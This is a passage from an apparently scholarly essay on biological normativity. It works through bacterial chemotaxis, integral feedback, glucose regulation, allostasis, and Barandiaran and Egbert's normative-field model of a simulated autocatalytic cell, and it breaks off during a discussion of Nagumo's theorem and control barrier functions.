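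They suspected that bacteria compare the present with the past instead. To test this, they moved cells of *Salmonella typhimurium* from one uniform concentration of serine, an amino acid that attracts them, to another, mixing them in within about a fifth of a second. By the time observers began to watch, the serine was the same everywhere, so a cell that compared its two ends would have found no difference. Cells that had gone from no serine to 0.76 millimolar swam unusually smoothly, and after some changes in concentration this lasted as long as five minutes. Cells that had gone from 1 millimolar to 0.24 tumbled and changed direction constantly, then returned to normal within about 12 seconds. In a blind test of 15 cases, two observers correctly identified every rise, fall and absence of change.

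The cells whose serine concentration had fallen to 0.24 millimolar tumbled more than control cells that had never had any serine. Average swimming speed was almost the same at 0, 0.01 and 1 millimolar. The cells were responding to the change in concentration and hardly at all to its level.

Each tumble points the cell in a random new direction. The cell tumbles less often when the concentration is rising and more often when it is falling, so it spends more time travelling up the gradient than down it.

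*E. coli* works in the same way, and *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) measured how far back its comparison reaches. The cell gives the past second a positive weight and the three seconds before that a negative weight, and responds to the difference. Suppose, for simplicity, that the weights are flat and balance each other, and that the concentration is $c_0$ now and has been rising at a steady rate $r$. The average over the past second is $c_0 - 0.5r$, and the average over the previous three seconds is $c_0 - 2.5r$. The difference is

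$$(c_0 - 0.5r) - (c_0 - 2.5r) = 2r$$

The level $c_0$ drops out, leaving only the rate. Mutants that could not add or remove methyl groups on their receptors still responded to concentrations over the past second but did not compare them with earlier ones. After a small step in concentration, they failed to adapt for up to 12 seconds. The methyl groups serve as the cell's short-term memory (*Importance of Multiple Methylation Sites in Escherichia coli Chemotaxis*).

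Bacteria are therefore a good example of organisms that detect a rate and act on it, but they fit the rest of Di Paolo's definition less well. Macnab and Koshland's cells were swimming in a medium with 1 per cent glycerol, which they could use as food, so they were probably nowhere near starving when they reacted to the loss of serine. Either almost every state is "sufficiently close" to the boundary, or this response does not depend on closeness. The cells were also measuring serine in the water, which is not an essential variable. A fall in serine around a cell is at most a sign that its own supplies will fall later.

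*Individual bacterial cells can use spatial sensing of chemical gradients* reports that bacteria crawling on surfaces can detect a gradient by comparing concentrations across their own bodies, rather than over time. Such a cell can detect which direction would bring better conditions even when conditions where it is are not changing.

### Integral feedback: offsetting a drift without measuring it

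Many regulated quantities return to their former value after a disturbance even if whatever disturbed them is still there. Simple feedback does not achieve this. Suppose that a quantity $y$ has a desired value $y_0$ and drifts upwards at a constant rate $d$, and that the organism pushes it back with a strength proportional to the error:

$$\dot{y} = d - a(y - y_0)$$

The quantity stops moving at $y = y_0 + d/a$. If the drift $d$ is 2 units an hour and $a$ is 4 per hour, $y$ settles half a unit too high, and if the drift doubles, so does the error. The error can't disappear, because the organism would then stop counteracting the drift.

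Integral feedback adds a store, $z$, which accumulates the error over time:

$$\dot{y} = d - a(y - y_0) - kz, \qquad \dot{z} = y - y_0$$

As long as $y$ is above $y_0$, $z$ keeps growing, and so does the compensation $kz$. When the system settles, $z$ has stopped changing, which is possible only if $y = y_0$. The first equation then gives $kz = d$, so the compensation equals the drift. The system reaches this balance without measuring $d$, because any other size of the store $z$ would leave an error that changes it.

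In a cell, the store can be a molecule. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* describes the usual arrangement, in which the regulated quantity $y$ drives the molecule's production while the cell breaks the molecule down at a constant rate. If the production rate is $\alpha y$ and the breakdown rate is $\delta$, the molecule's level changes at the rate $\alpha y - \delta$ and settles only when $y = \delta/\alpha$. This ratio is the set point, and the cell has no record of it apart from the two rates that cancel there.

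In *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000) found an integral feedback loop in a leading model of bacterial swimming. They argued that a system needs some form of integral control to return exactly to its former value despite large variations in its components. However, *Evolutionary Stability of Small Molecular Regulatory Networks That Exhibit Near-Perfect Adaptation* suggests that perfect adaptation may be extremely rare and that a near-perfect return might be good enough for a cell.

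In the bacterium, the quantity that returns to its former value is the activity of the receptors, and the store is their methylation. Let $A$ be the activity, $A_0$ its resting level, $m$ the methylation and $L$ the concentration of attractant. In a simplified form, with suitable units,

$$A - A_0 = m - L, \qquad \dot{m} = -k(A - A_0)$$

If $L$ is constant, methylation changes until $A = A_0$. If $L$ rises steadily, methylation lags behind it and $A - A_0$ settles at $-\dot{L}/k$, proportional to the rate of change. Higher activity causes tumbling, so the cell tumbles less as the concentration rises. The loop that holds receptor activity at a target value therefore also lets the cell detect a tendency in its surroundings.

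The constant $k$ determines how long the cell's memory lasts. Andrews, Yi and Iglesias (2006), in *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, varied $k$ in simulated cells and measured how far they climbed a gradient in 80 seconds. With $k$ at 3.4 per second, a memory of about a third of a second, the cells climbed about 250 micrometres. With a memory of about 25 seconds they climbed 90, because they were slow to notice that they had changed direction. With a memory of less than a tenth of a second they climbed 70, because they responded to random fluctuations. The best memory length, and so the best interval over which these simulated cells could measure a tendency, also depended on how noisy the signal was and how quickly random motion knocked them off course.

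Integral feedback on its own is best described as regulation to a target value. It compensates for tendencies very well, but it responds to accumulated error and works just as exactly when the set point is harmful.

### Blood glucose

Healthy people keep their fasting blood glucose within about 10 per cent of 5 millimolar (mM), which is about 0.09 per cent in the units that Ashby used. The beta cells of the pancreas secrete insulin, a hormone that lowers glucose by increasing its uptake into tissues and reducing its production. The body's sensitivity to insulin varies almost tenfold between people and over a lifetime. Yet after the same meal, glucose rises and falls in much the same way in most healthy people.

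Karin, Swisa and colleagues (2016), in *Dynamical compensation in physiological circuits*, explain this with a model that Topp and colleagues had published in 2000:

$$\dot{G} = u_0 + u(t) - (C + S_i I)\,G$$

$$\dot{I} = p\beta\,\rho(G) - \gamma I$$

$$\dot{\beta} = \beta\,h(G)$$

$G$ is glucose, which enters the blood from the body's own production, $u_0$, and from meals, $u(t)$. The body removes some of it without insulin, at the rate $C$, and the rest in proportion to the insulin level $I$ and to insulin sensitivity $S_i$. Each unit of beta-cell mass $\beta$ secretes insulin at a rate that depends on $p$ and rises with glucose through $\rho(G)$, and the body clears insulin at the rate $\gamma$. In the third equation, glucose also changes the beta-cell mass, but much more slowly. $h(G)$ is the production rate of beta cells minus their removal rate, and it is zero at the set point $G_0$.

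With the parameter values that Karin and colleagues used, the body's own production would raise glucose by about 2 mM an hour if nothing removed it. Holding glucose at 5 mM requires about 11 microunits of insulin per millilitre. If insulin sensitivity halves and beta-cell mass stays the same, the equations give a new fasting level of about 6.6 mM. At that level, beta cells form faster than they are removed, so their mass grows until it has doubled. Insulin is then at about 23 microunits per millilitre, and glucose is back at 5 mM.

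The return to 5 mM is integral feedback again, with beta-cell mass as the store. Karin and colleagues' own contribution concerns the whole curve. They define dynamical compensation as follows. Take a system with an input $u(t)$, an output $y$ and a parameter $s$. The system compensates dynamically for $s$ if, for any two values of $s$ and every input,

$$y(t, s_1) = y(t, s_2)$$

The system starts at a steady state each time. A system can return exactly to its former resting level and still fail this test, for example by reaching a higher peak after a meal. Ordinary linear integral feedback fails it.

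The glucose model passes, and the proof is short. Define two scaled quantities, $\hat{I} = S_i I$ and $\hat{\beta} = p S_i \beta$, and substitute them into the equations:

$$\dot{G} = u_0 + u(t) - (C + \hat{I})\,G, \qquad \dot{\hat{I}} = \hat{\beta}\rho(G) - \gamma\hat{I}, \qquad \dot{\hat{\beta}} = \hat{\beta}\,h(G)$$

Both $S_i$ and $p$ have disappeared from the equations. The steady-state values of the scaled quantities don't depend on them either, so glucose follows the same curve after a given meal whatever their values. But if sensitivity halves, the unscaled beta-cell mass and insulin both double.

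Karin and colleagues compared this prediction with published 24-hour measurements of people with normal weight and of obese people with insulin resistance. The groups' insulin curves had a similar shape once each was divided by its fasting level, as predicted. The measurements were group averages, though, which Karin and colleagues note can hide differences between individuals.

*Dynamic compensation, parameter identifiability, and equivariances* points out that the definition is equivalent to non-identifiability, a familiar concept in modelling, which means that a parameter's value can't be recovered by measuring the output. *Dynamical compensation and structural identifiability* (2017) objects that two parameter values could give the same glucose curve while one of them implies unrealistic insulin levels. It argues that compensation is a claim about physiology and needs more support than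 matching output curves. This is a fair objection to the definition, but it is weaker in the glucose case, where researchers have also measured insulin.

A norm based on glucose levels alone would miss the difference between two people who have identical glucose curves all day, when the second needs twice as much insulin and twice the beta-cell mass. By Di Paolo's measure, the second person has a stronger tendency to offset and uses more resources to do so, although glucose never goes near a dangerous level. Doctors have good reason to care about this difference because the second person may have less capacity left to compensate for a further drop in insulin sensitivity.

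Karin and colleagues describe three failures of this regulation that Topp's group had identified. In one, the production or removal rate of beta cells changes so that the two rates are equal at a higher glucose level. The body then holds glucose at that level as precisely as it used to hold it at 5 mM. If the set point were the norm, nothing would be wrong with this patient. The set point is therefore part of norm-following, and something else has to make 5 mM better than a level that damages tissue.

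In another, beta cells are removed faster than they are produced at every glucose level and die out, which may happen in type 1 diabetes. The remaining one depends on how fast insulin sensitivity declines. Very high glucose is toxic to beta cells, so the model has a second glucose level, well above the normal one, at which their production and removal balance. Below this level, high glucose makes beta-cell mass grow, which brings glucose down, but above it beta cells die, insulin falls and glucose rises further. Beta-cell mass can keep up with a slow decline in insulin sensitivity, but if a decline of the same size happens too quickly, glucose passes the second level before the cells have adapted, and they are eliminated. Beta-cell mass turns over by less than 1 per cent a day in the model, so even a decline over a long period can be too fast. A limit on glucose alone would not distinguish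 the two declines at the outset, because both begin and end at the same insulin sensitivity.

Glucose regulation therefore supports a mixed account of norms. It needs a target value and a capacity to match the drift. It also needs limits, because high glucose does damage and a steep fall after a meal can lead to dangerously low glucose. Karin and colleagues mention such falls to explain why the shape of the curve matters. But the fall is dangerous mainly because of how low glucose then gets, so this example supports boundaries more than a separate norm about rates.

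### Set points, ranges and regulation ahead of need

"Fasting glucose stays between 4.5 and 5.5 mM" and "fasting glucose has a set point of 5 mM" describe different kinds of regulation. Regulation around a set point corrects any deviation, while regulation within a range begins only when the quantity reaches an edge, so the interior of the range is a neutral zone in Di Paolo's sense. In the glucose model, insulin secretion rises smoothly with glucose, so there is no neutral zone. An apparent range across a population can be a spread of individual set points. Karin and colleagues calculate that changing the production rate of beta cells by 50 per cent would move the set point by less than 10 per cent.

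An organism may regulate to a set point or to a range. Both are compatible with Ashby's view that regulation starts inside the limits of life, so we can infer little from the difference about where the organism's norms come from.

Allostasis, in which an organism changes its settings to suit the demands it is about to meet, makes it harder to identify norms with target values. For example, a runner's heart speeds up before the race starts. A system that simply maintained the resting heart rate would correct this increase as an error.

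Khan (2025), in *[Social] Allostasis*, turned the idea into a simulation. Groups of six artificial animals searched for food, and each had an energy level between 0 and 1. Some of them always aimed at 0.7. The others had a set point $s$ that could move between 0.5 and 1:

$$\dot{s} = -2\dot{C} + 0.001\,(0.7 - s)$$

Here $C$ is a signal modelled on the stress hormone cortisol. It rises when the animal is short of energy or company and sees little of either around it. If $C$ rises quickly by 0.05, the set point drops from 0.7 to about 0.6, and the animal makes do with less. Once $C$ stops changing, the set point drifts back, covering half the distance in about 700 time steps. Khan found that animals with adjustable set points remained viable longer than those with fixed ones.

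The "anticipation" in this model is modest, because $C$ responds only to present shortages and surroundings. This response helps if present scarcity is a sign of future scarcity. The model still separates the target from the condition for viability, which a fixed set point tends to treat as one. The target moved, while the viability condition, energy above 0, did not change. Lowering the target was good for the animals because of that limit and because of how quickly they could expect to use and replace energy.

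Allostasis therefore supports treating norms as tendencies rather than fixed targets, but some of these tendencies have not begun yet. When the runner's heart speeds up before the race, the body is not drifting towards any limit, and it may not be "sufficiently close" to one either. Di Paolo's definition covers this case only if a tendency can include what will happen once the race has started.

### Homeorhesis: keeping to a path

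Waddington called holding a course of change steady "homeorhesis". A child who stops growing during a long illness often grows faster than usual afterwards, until the child's height is close to the curve it was following before. Homeostasis in the ordinary sense would have nothing to correct here, because the illness disturbed the path of growth without changing the child's height.

If $x^*(t)$ is the path, the organism has to keep $x(t) - x^*(t)$ small and, even when it is exactly on the path, keep changing at the rate $\dot{x}^*(t)$. A rate of zero is therefore a failure for a growing embryo, although it is what a mammal needs to hold its temperature at 37°C.

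The embryo's growth is the clearest case of a standard that applies to a rate, but it does not fit the idea that tendencies are to be compensated, because growth is a tendency the embryo has to maintain. Di Paolo's definition divides tendencies by whether they approach the boundary of viability, and an embryo that has just stopped growing may be some distance from that boundary.

We also need to explain what makes a particular path the right one. If it is only the average for the species, it is the kind of statistical norm that Canguilhem rejected. A better answer is that later stages depend on earlier ones. A mammal's lungs, for example, must be able to take up oxygen by birth. This gives development a deadline, a boundary in time, which lungs can meet whether they mature early or late. The deadline explains why development must keep up a minimum pace, but not why an organism returns to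 one particular curve among the many that would have kept it alive.

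## The normative field: a model in which norms come from metabolic rates

Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity refers to tendencies and to states "sufficiently close" to a boundary, but gives no way to measure either. Barandiaran and Egbert tried to supply one by simulating a very simple cell. They claim that normativity is "not only a question of boundaries or constraints" but also of tendencies that an organism has to compensate for. They still identify the boundaries of the states from which the cell will die, but they add a measure of how much a declining cell's conditions must improve for it to recover.

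The idea goes back to an artificial life conference in Paris, where Egbert and Barandiaran (2011) presented *Quantifying normative behaviour and precariousness in adaptive agency*, an attempt to measure both.

### A metabolism in one equation

The simulated metabolism has two quantities. $[A]$ is the concentration of autocatalysts, which are molecules that help to make more of their own kind, and it stands for everything in the cell's metabolic network. $[F]$ is the concentration of food, which stands for all the material and energy that the network needs. Two reactions connect them:

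$$2A + F \rightleftharpoons 3A, \qquad A \rightarrow \text{waste}$$

Two molecules of A turn a molecule of food into a third A, and this reaction can also run backwards. Meanwhile A breaks down by itself into waste that has no further effect. Together these reactions change the concentration of A at the rate

$$\frac{d[A]}{dt} = -\frac{k_b[A]^3}{6} + \frac{k_f[F][A]^2}{2} - k_d[A]$$

The terms represent the backward reaction, the forward reaction and the breakdown. Barandiaran and Egbert set $k_b = 0.45$, $k_f = 1$ and $k_d = 1$.

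The powers of $[A]$ largely determine how the cell behaves. Production needs two molecules of A to meet, so halving $[A]$ cuts production to a quarter but only halves breakdown. A cell with very little A therefore loses A faster than it makes it, even with plenty of food. When $[A]$ is very high, the backward reaction dominates and $[A]$ falls again. Between these extremes, the cell can grow if it has enough food.

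To find the equilibria, where $[A]$ stops changing, set the rate to zero. One solution is $[A] = 0$. Dividing by $[A]$ and putting in the constants gives the others:

$$0.075[A]^2 - 0.5[F][A] + 1 = 0, \qquad [A] = \frac{0.5[F] \pm \sqrt{0.25[F]^2 - 0.3}}{0.15}$$

If $[F] = 1.4$, the square root is about 0.436, and the solutions are about 1.76 and 7.57. The equilibrium at 7.57 is stable, so the cell returns to it after a small disturbance. The equilibrium at 1.76 is unstable. A cell just above it grows until it reaches 7.57, while a cell just below it shrinks towards zero.

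With less food, the two solutions move closer together. They meet when the expression under the root is zero, at $[F] = 2\sqrt{0.3}$, or about 1.095 (Barandiaran and Egbert give 1.09). This is a bifurcation, a point where the number of equilibria changes. At any constant food level below it, the only equilibrium is $[A] = 0$, so the cell dies however much A it starts with.

For other constants, the bifurcation is at

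$$[F] = \frac{2}{k_f}\sqrt{\frac{2k_bk_d}{3}}$$

If A broke down twice as fast, the cell would need a food level of about 1.55 instead of 1.095. The model's norms come from metabolic rates in the sense that Barandiaran and Egbert set the reaction rates rather than the limit itself, and the limit followed from them. They chose the reactions to give the system two stable states, so we would expect a threshold, but the equation determines where it lies and how it would move if the chemistry changed.

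### When a decline is dangerous

Whether a falling $[A]$ is bad for the cell depends on the food level. The following rates, calculated from the equation for a cell with $[A] = 5$, show this.

| $[F]$ | Gain from food | Loss to backward reaction | Loss to breakdown | Net rate | What happens if $[F]$ stays constant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 1.0 | 12.5 | 9.375 | 5 | −1.875 | $[A]$ falls towards 0 |
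| 1.1 | 13.75 | 9.375 | 5 | −0.625 | $[A]$ falls to 4 and stays there |
| 1.15 | 14.375 | 9.375 | 5 | 0 | $[A]$ stays at 5 |
| 1.4 | 17.5 | 9.375 | 5 | +3.125 | $[A]$ rises to 7.57 |

At food levels of both 1.0 and 1.1, the cell is losing A. At 1.0 it will die unless something changes, but at 1.1 it is settling at a smaller size. One therefore has to follow a tendency to its end, and not just know its direction, to tell whether the cell is in danger of dying.

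Barandiaran and Egbert do this for every combination of $[A]$ and $[F]$, and divide the combinations into regions:

- In the **living region**, the system maintains its organisation. In this model, that means any $[A]$ above zero.
- In the **dead region**, $[A]$ is zero.
- In the **viable region**, which is part of the living region, the system will go on living if its conditions stay as they are. Here the cell tends towards the stable equilibrium with $[A]$ above zero.
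- In the **precarious region**, the system is alive but will die unless its conditions change. A suitable change can still save it.
- In the **terminal region**, the system is still alive but will die however its conditions change.

Ashby's region of survival contained only the animal's own variables. Barandiaran and Egbert's viability space also includes conditions outside the organism, because the same $[A]$ can be safe at one food level and fatal at another. A cell with $[A] = 2$ is viable at a food level of 1.4 but precarious at 1.2. The precarious region also replaces Di Paolo's "sufficiently close" criterion. A cell needs to act when its present conditions would eventually kill it, whether or not it is near death.

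We can calculate the edge of the viable region from the equilibrium equation. If $[A]$ is above about 3.65, the cell is viable at any food level above 1.095. With less A, it needs

$$[F] > 0.15[A] + \frac{2}{[A]}$$

which is 1.3 at $[A] = 2$ and 2.15 at $[A] = 1$. A shrinking cell needs richer and richer surroundings to recover.

The terminal region is less well supported, because according to the equation, enough food would rescue any cell with some A left. A cell at $[A] = 0.1$ would need a food level of just over 20 to recover. A terminal region exists only if something limits how far or how fast $[F]$ can rise. Barandiaran and Egbert suggest the permeability of the cell's membrane as an example, but give no figure for the limit.

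The cell also never quite dies under the equation, because near zero $[A]$ halves about every 0.7 units of time and so approaches zero without reaching it. Barandiaran and Egbert still define death as the complete loss of catalysts, but the norm now applies much earlier, when the cell enters the precarious region.

### How much must conditions improve?

At each point of the precarious region, the normative field is the smallest constant increase in $[F]$ that would bring the cell into the viable region before it reached the terminal region. Barandiaran and Egbert draw the field as arrows pointing towards more food. Where $[F]$ is low, the arrows are long if $[A]$ is also low, because the cell has little time left, and short if $[A]$ is high, because the cell has more time to reach better conditions.

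The "constant increase" is defined only in words, with no formula or procedure for calculating it. The phrase could mean a single step to a new food level that then stays constant, or a steady rise at a constant rate. The difference affects how much the theory relies on tendencies.

If the food level rises in a single step, the cell needs only enough extra food to reach the edge of the viable region. At a food level of 1.0, this is about 0.1 for a cell with $[A] = 5$, 0.3 for $[A] = 2$ and 1.15 for $[A] = 1$. Because the increase is immediate, the cell's rate of decline doesn't matter. The field is then the distance to the edge of the viable region, although the reaction rates determine where that edge is.

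A steady rise fits their explanation better, because they refer to the time that the cell has left. The food level now has to catch up with a cell that is shrinking and therefore needs more food all the time. At low $[A]$ the backward reaction hardly matters. If we leave it out and write $w$ for $1/[A]$, the equation becomes

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = w - \frac{[F]}{2}$$

Suppose that the food level starts at $F_0$ and rises at a constant rate $r$, while $[A]$ starts at $A_0$. Solving the equation shows that the cell recovers only if

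$$r > \frac{2}{A_0} - F_0$$

At a food level of 1.0, a cell with $[A] = 1$ needs the food to rise by at least 1 unit per unit of time to survive, and a cell with $[A] = 0.5$ needs a rise of at least 3. The backward reaction makes both figures slightly higher. If the food rises more slowly, the cell dies however long the rise continues, because the amount of food it needs grows faster than the amount it has. This minimum exists even if $[F]$ can rise without limit, so the field would not need a terminal region to have definite values.

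On either reading, the normative field is a change in $[F]$, so it differs from the tendency, which is the rate at which $[A]$ is changing. The cell compensates by altering the conditions on which its metabolism depends, much as a cold animal can move into the sun instead of shivering.

The field is also zero everywhere in the viable region, so it distinguishes degrees of need only among precarious states. A cell at $[A] = 4$ and $[F] = 1.1$ and one at $[A] = 7.57$ and $[F] = 1.4$ are both at a stable equilibrium, so the field is zero for both. But if the food level dropped by 0.01 and stayed there, the smaller cell would slowly die, while the larger one would hardly change. Barrett's complaint that boundary-based norms treat every permitted state as equally good therefore still applies inside the viable region.

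### Climbing towards food

A field of required changes does not make the cell do anything, so to study behaviour, Barandiaran and Egbert put their model metabolism into a simulated cell that can move. Food is most concentrated at one point and becomes scarcer with distance from that point.

One way of moving in the model is based on the runs and tumbles of *E. coli*. Every 0.01 units of time, the cell compares the food level with the level one step earlier, and a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 distorts the comparison. If the result is zero or positive, the cell runs. If the result is negative, it tumbles, unless it tumbled less than 0.1 units of time ago.

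Where the food level rises by 1 per unit of distance, a cell heading straight for the peak gains only 0.01 in one step, so the error will make it wrongly detect a fall about one time in six.

They show the paths of three such cells, which started at different distances from the peak and ran for 500 steps. One moved slightly away from the food at first. It turned back when its $[A]$ was about 2, but didn't reach the food in time and entered the terminal region. Another started in the precarious region, moved towards the food, went the wrong way for a while and then reached the viable region. It later left, came back and stayed. The third also survived.

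Barandiaran and Egbert wanted to capture cases like the cell that went the wrong way and recovered. Its mistake was bad for it at the time, even though the cell survived.

Their other way of moving leaves out the randomness. The cell always heads straight for the peak, at a speed proportional to its distance $x$ from it. With $[F] = 2e^{-x^2}$ and $dx/dt = -0.1x$, the food level around the cell rises at the rate

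$$\frac{d[F]}{dt} = 0.2\,[F]\ln\frac{2}{[F]}$$

Every cell moving in this way ends up at the peak, where $[F] = 2$, though some are dead by then. The living equilibrium there is at $[A] \approx 12.2$, and an unstable one is at about 1.09. Barandiaran and Egbert traced the path that ends exactly at the unstable equilibrium. This path separates the starting points that lead to life from those that lead to death. The starting points that lead to life include part of the precarious region, so perfect climbing saves some cells that would have died if they had stayed where they were.

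Two cells that both start at a food level of 1.0 illustrate this. The one with $[A] = 5$ would die if it stayed still. If it climbs, the food level passes 1.095 after about 0.7 units of time, while $[A]$ is still about 4.4, and the cell survives. The one with $[A] = 2$ moves in exactly the same way and meets exactly the same food, but it needs a level of 1.3 even before it begins to shrink. It dies on the way to the peak. (These results come from integrating the two equations numerically.)

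Barandiaran and Egbert divide a cell's precarious states into the adaptive region, where the cell's behaviour can save it, and the futile region, where it can't. Both regions depend on how the cell moves and where the food is, so a faster swimmer would have a larger adaptive region. The terminal region depends only on limits within the cell.

The general definition places a state in the adaptive region if at least one possible path from it leads to viability. This works well for perfect climbing, where each state has only one path. A cell that tumbles at random has many possible paths, and a single path to viability would put a state in the adaptive region even if survival from it were very unlikely. The probability of survival from each state would be more informative.

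### Norm-following as correlation with the field

Barandiaran and Egbert define behaviour as norm-following if its effect in the viability space correlates positively with the normative field. In the precarious region of their model, the cell therefore follows the norm when it moves towards more food and goes against it when it moves towards less. Behaviour that has no correlation with the field is neutral towards the norm, though a cell that behaves neutrally in the precarious region dies.

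The general definition also requires the system itself to drive the change. If a current carries a cell up the gradient, the cell's food level improves as much as if it had swum there, but the cell has not followed a norm.

They also distinguish the direction of the behaviour from its size. A cell can move towards food but too slowly, so that its behaviour matches the direction of the arrows but not their length. The cell that starts with $[A] = 2$ does this, following the norm until it dies. On Beer's definition, its behaviour stops being adaptive once it fails to keep the cell alive. Barandiaran and Egbert's definition seems closer to how we judge animals, since an antelope that runs from a lion as fast as it can has not done the wrong thing if the lion catches it.

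They don't specify a statistical measure for the correlation or the period over which to calculate it. The period matters because a run-and-tumble cell can move the wrong way for a short time but the right way overall. They also count the surviving cell's departure from the viable region among its failures to correlate positively with the field. But the field is zero in that region, so on their definition the cell was behaving neutrally until it crossed the edge. Many of us would say it was already making a mistake when it headed for the edge.

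### Norms that do not cause anything

Barandiaran and Egbert describe norms as "virtual". The normative field summarises what would happen to the cell under various conditions, and how those conditions would have to change for the cell to survive. Nothing in the cell's present state contains this field. Barandiaran and Egbert conclude that norms have no causal effect on the organism, although the norms arise from its organisation.

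Christensen and Bickhard's criticism that the selected-effect account makes functions causally idle does not apply in the same way to the normative field. The field is idle only in the way that a rope's breaking point is idle while nobody pulls on the rope. An animal's accidental double would have the same metabolic rates as the original, and therefore the same normative field, and those rates would also determine whether the double lives.

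A norm can therefore apply to an organism that can't detect it. Carbon monoxide has no smell, but it is still bad for someone asleep in a room filling with it.

### What the model leaves out

The model has only one metabolic variable and one external condition, so the required change is always an increase in food, and only its size varies. An animal that needs food, water and warmth might recover in several ways. Barandiaran and Egbert say its normative field might need a more complicated mathematical form, but they offer no general method for finding it.

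Some organisms may have no viable region at all, at least over part of their lives. A lizard, for example, might overheat if it stayed in the sun and become fatally cold if it stayed in the shade. Any fixed set of conditions would kill it, but it could survive by moving back and forth. Barandiaran and Egbert allow for this by extending the general definition of the field so that the required change can also take an organism to a precarious state with the opposite tendency, as when an overheating lizard moves to a place where it will start to cool.

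The boundary between viable and precarious also depends on the level of detail. A cell that looks safe when we consider only its total metabolism may contain proteins that will fail unless other parts of the cell replace them. Barandiaran and Egbert say that most natural cases involve several such levels, and that we can find a region free of precariousness only if we assume the lower levels are working normally. Their definitions could also apply to an organ, with the rest of the body as its surroundings.

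The simulated cell can't change its own chemistry either, whereas an animal given gradually increasing doses of a poison may come to tolerate an amount that would have killed it at the start. *Modelling the prebiotic origins of regulation and agency in evolving protocell ecologies* describes simulated protocells with a similar ability. Their catalysts and transporters take up and process nutrients, and other mechanisms adjust how these work as the surroundings change. Such regulation would move the edges of the viable region, so a state could stop being precarious without any change in the food.

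Barandiaran and Egbert model only the part of agency that involves norms, and don't claim to have simulated an agent. They accept that a single autocatalytic reaction may not be enough to make a biological individual, and that their cell's surroundings determine its behaviour too completely for it to count as acting.

### Following a norm blindly

The chemistry in the cell determines what is good for it, but the rule for moving responds only to food outside. Movement affects metabolism, but not the other way round. This works because more food is always good in this model. If a mutation set $k_f$ to zero, so that the cell could no longer use food, it would keep climbing towards the peak while it died. Barandiaran and Egbert say that such a system can follow a norm "blindly", and doubt whether it is really an agent.

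They propose making behaviour depend on $[A]$ as well. They had already explored this idea with Di Paolo in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis* (Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo, 2010), which presented what they described as the simplest artificial protocell that could steer by its own metabolism. Since the 1960s, biologists had mostly studied bacterial chemotaxis as if it were independent of metabolism, but newer experiments had found many cases in which the two were connected. *Bacterial Chemotaxis* uses a similar model to compare the conditions in which each kind of steering can regulate a cell's surroundings appropriately.

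*Self-preserving mechanisms in motile oil droplets* describes how researchers can test whether steering in real bacteria depends on metabolism by changing what the bacteria need. If mutants that can no longer metabolise a substance still swim towards it, their steering must be independent of metabolism. Bacteria whose steering depends on metabolism can adjust when their own needs change. They can also respond appropriately to substances that neither they nor their ancestors have met before, since the effect on metabolism is enough to guide them.

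A connection to metabolism isn't enough by itself, however. Suppose a cell tumbled whenever its $[A]$ fell. At $[A] = 5$ and $[F] = 1.1$, it would start searching for better conditions even though $[A]$ was only settling at 4. It would do the same at $[A] = 9$ and $[F] = 1.4$, where it has more A than it can sustain at equilibrium. To respond only when it was precarious, the cell would need to combine information about $[A]$ and $[F]$, or have some other sign of where the fall in $[A]$ would end.

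### Bursting, moving and living with another cell

More food can harm a cell that can burst. *Viability Space Decomposition* (McShaffrey and Beer, 2026) studies a simulated cell with two kinds of molecule, each of which speeds up the production of the other from its own type of food. The cell dies if either concentration falls below 0.1, or if their total exceeds 20, which makes it burst. At constant food levels, the cell has a stable equilibrium at concentrations of about 13.8 and 4.7, a total of 18.5.

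Some cells head for this equilibrium but die before reaching it, because their path takes the total above 20. Tending towards a healthy state is therefore not enough for survival. Barandiaran and Egbert's general definition of the viable region accounts for this because it requires the system to stay alive throughout, whereas their simpler test considers only whether the cell tends towards a living equilibrium.

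McShaffrey and Beer calculated which starting states lead a cell to burst and which let it survive by reaching the equilibrium. They first looked for the point on the limit where the cell's state moves along the limit, neither crossing it nor turning back, and from which the cell then recovers. Running the equations backwards from that point gave them the curve that separates the two groups of starting states. A million simulated cells with different starting concentrations gave matching results.

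They also let the cell move between two opposing food gradients. It always heads for the food it needs to make whichever molecule is scarcer, so its internal state affects its movement, unlike in Barandiaran and Egbert's model. But this rule depends only on the ratio of the two molecules. It sends a cell with concentrations of 12 and 6 in the same direction as one with 2 and 1, although the larger cell may be in danger of bursting and the smaller one of starving. Calculating the boundaries also revealed small regions of fatal starting states that the simulations could easily have missed.

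In the last example, two cells affect each other through the substances they release. One cannot survive alone, because it either runs out of its vital molecule or bursts, depending on how much it has. The other can survive alone if it starts with enough. Together they can reach a state in which both live, though the second cell grows less than it would alone. The conditions for the first cell's survival therefore include another living cell, and the same internal state can become fatal if that other cell dies.

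McShaffrey and Beer's model has a richer set of outcomes than Barandiaran and Egbert's, but they chose its lower limit of 0.1 and upper limit of 20 themselves rather than deriving them from the cell's chemistry. *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology* (2025) looks for limits that do follow from a system's own dynamics, and finds a clear example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to fixed rules. A glider is a small pattern that moves across the grid by continually re-forming itself. Its limit of viability consists of the states from which the next step destroys the pattern, so the grid's rules determine the limit. According to the paper, systems this simple are about the most complex that researchers can currently understand in this way, and models of realistic cells are still well out of reach.

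## How boundaries and tendencies are related mathematically

Setting a lower limit on an energy store also restricts how the store may change, at least near the limit, because the store must fall before it can run out. A norm about tendencies could therefore be a norm about boundaries in different words. Control theory, the study of how to steer systems that change over time, can be used to check this. The two kinds of norm turn out to differ less than they appear to, but some of the difference remains.

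### What a limit implies about rates

In 1942 the Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo published a theorem about when a system stays within a given set of states. Let $h(x)$ be the margin between the state $x$ and the limit, so that the safe states are those with $h(x) \ge 0$ and the edge is where $h(x) = 0$. For an energy store $E$ that must not fall below 0, $h$ is simply $E$. If the system's velocity varies smoothly with its state, then a system that starts in a safe state always remains in one if and only if

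$$\dot{h}(x) \ge 0 \quad \text{at every } x \text{ where } h(x) = 0$$

In words, the velocity at the edge never points outward. It may point inward or along the edge, or it may be zero.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) adds the condition that the gradient of $h$ must not be zero at the edge. If we measured the margin of the energy store by $E^3$ instead of $E$, the safe states would be the same, but the margin would change at the rate $3E^2\dot{E}$, which is zero at $E = 0$ however fast the store is falling. A store about to run out would therefore pass the test.

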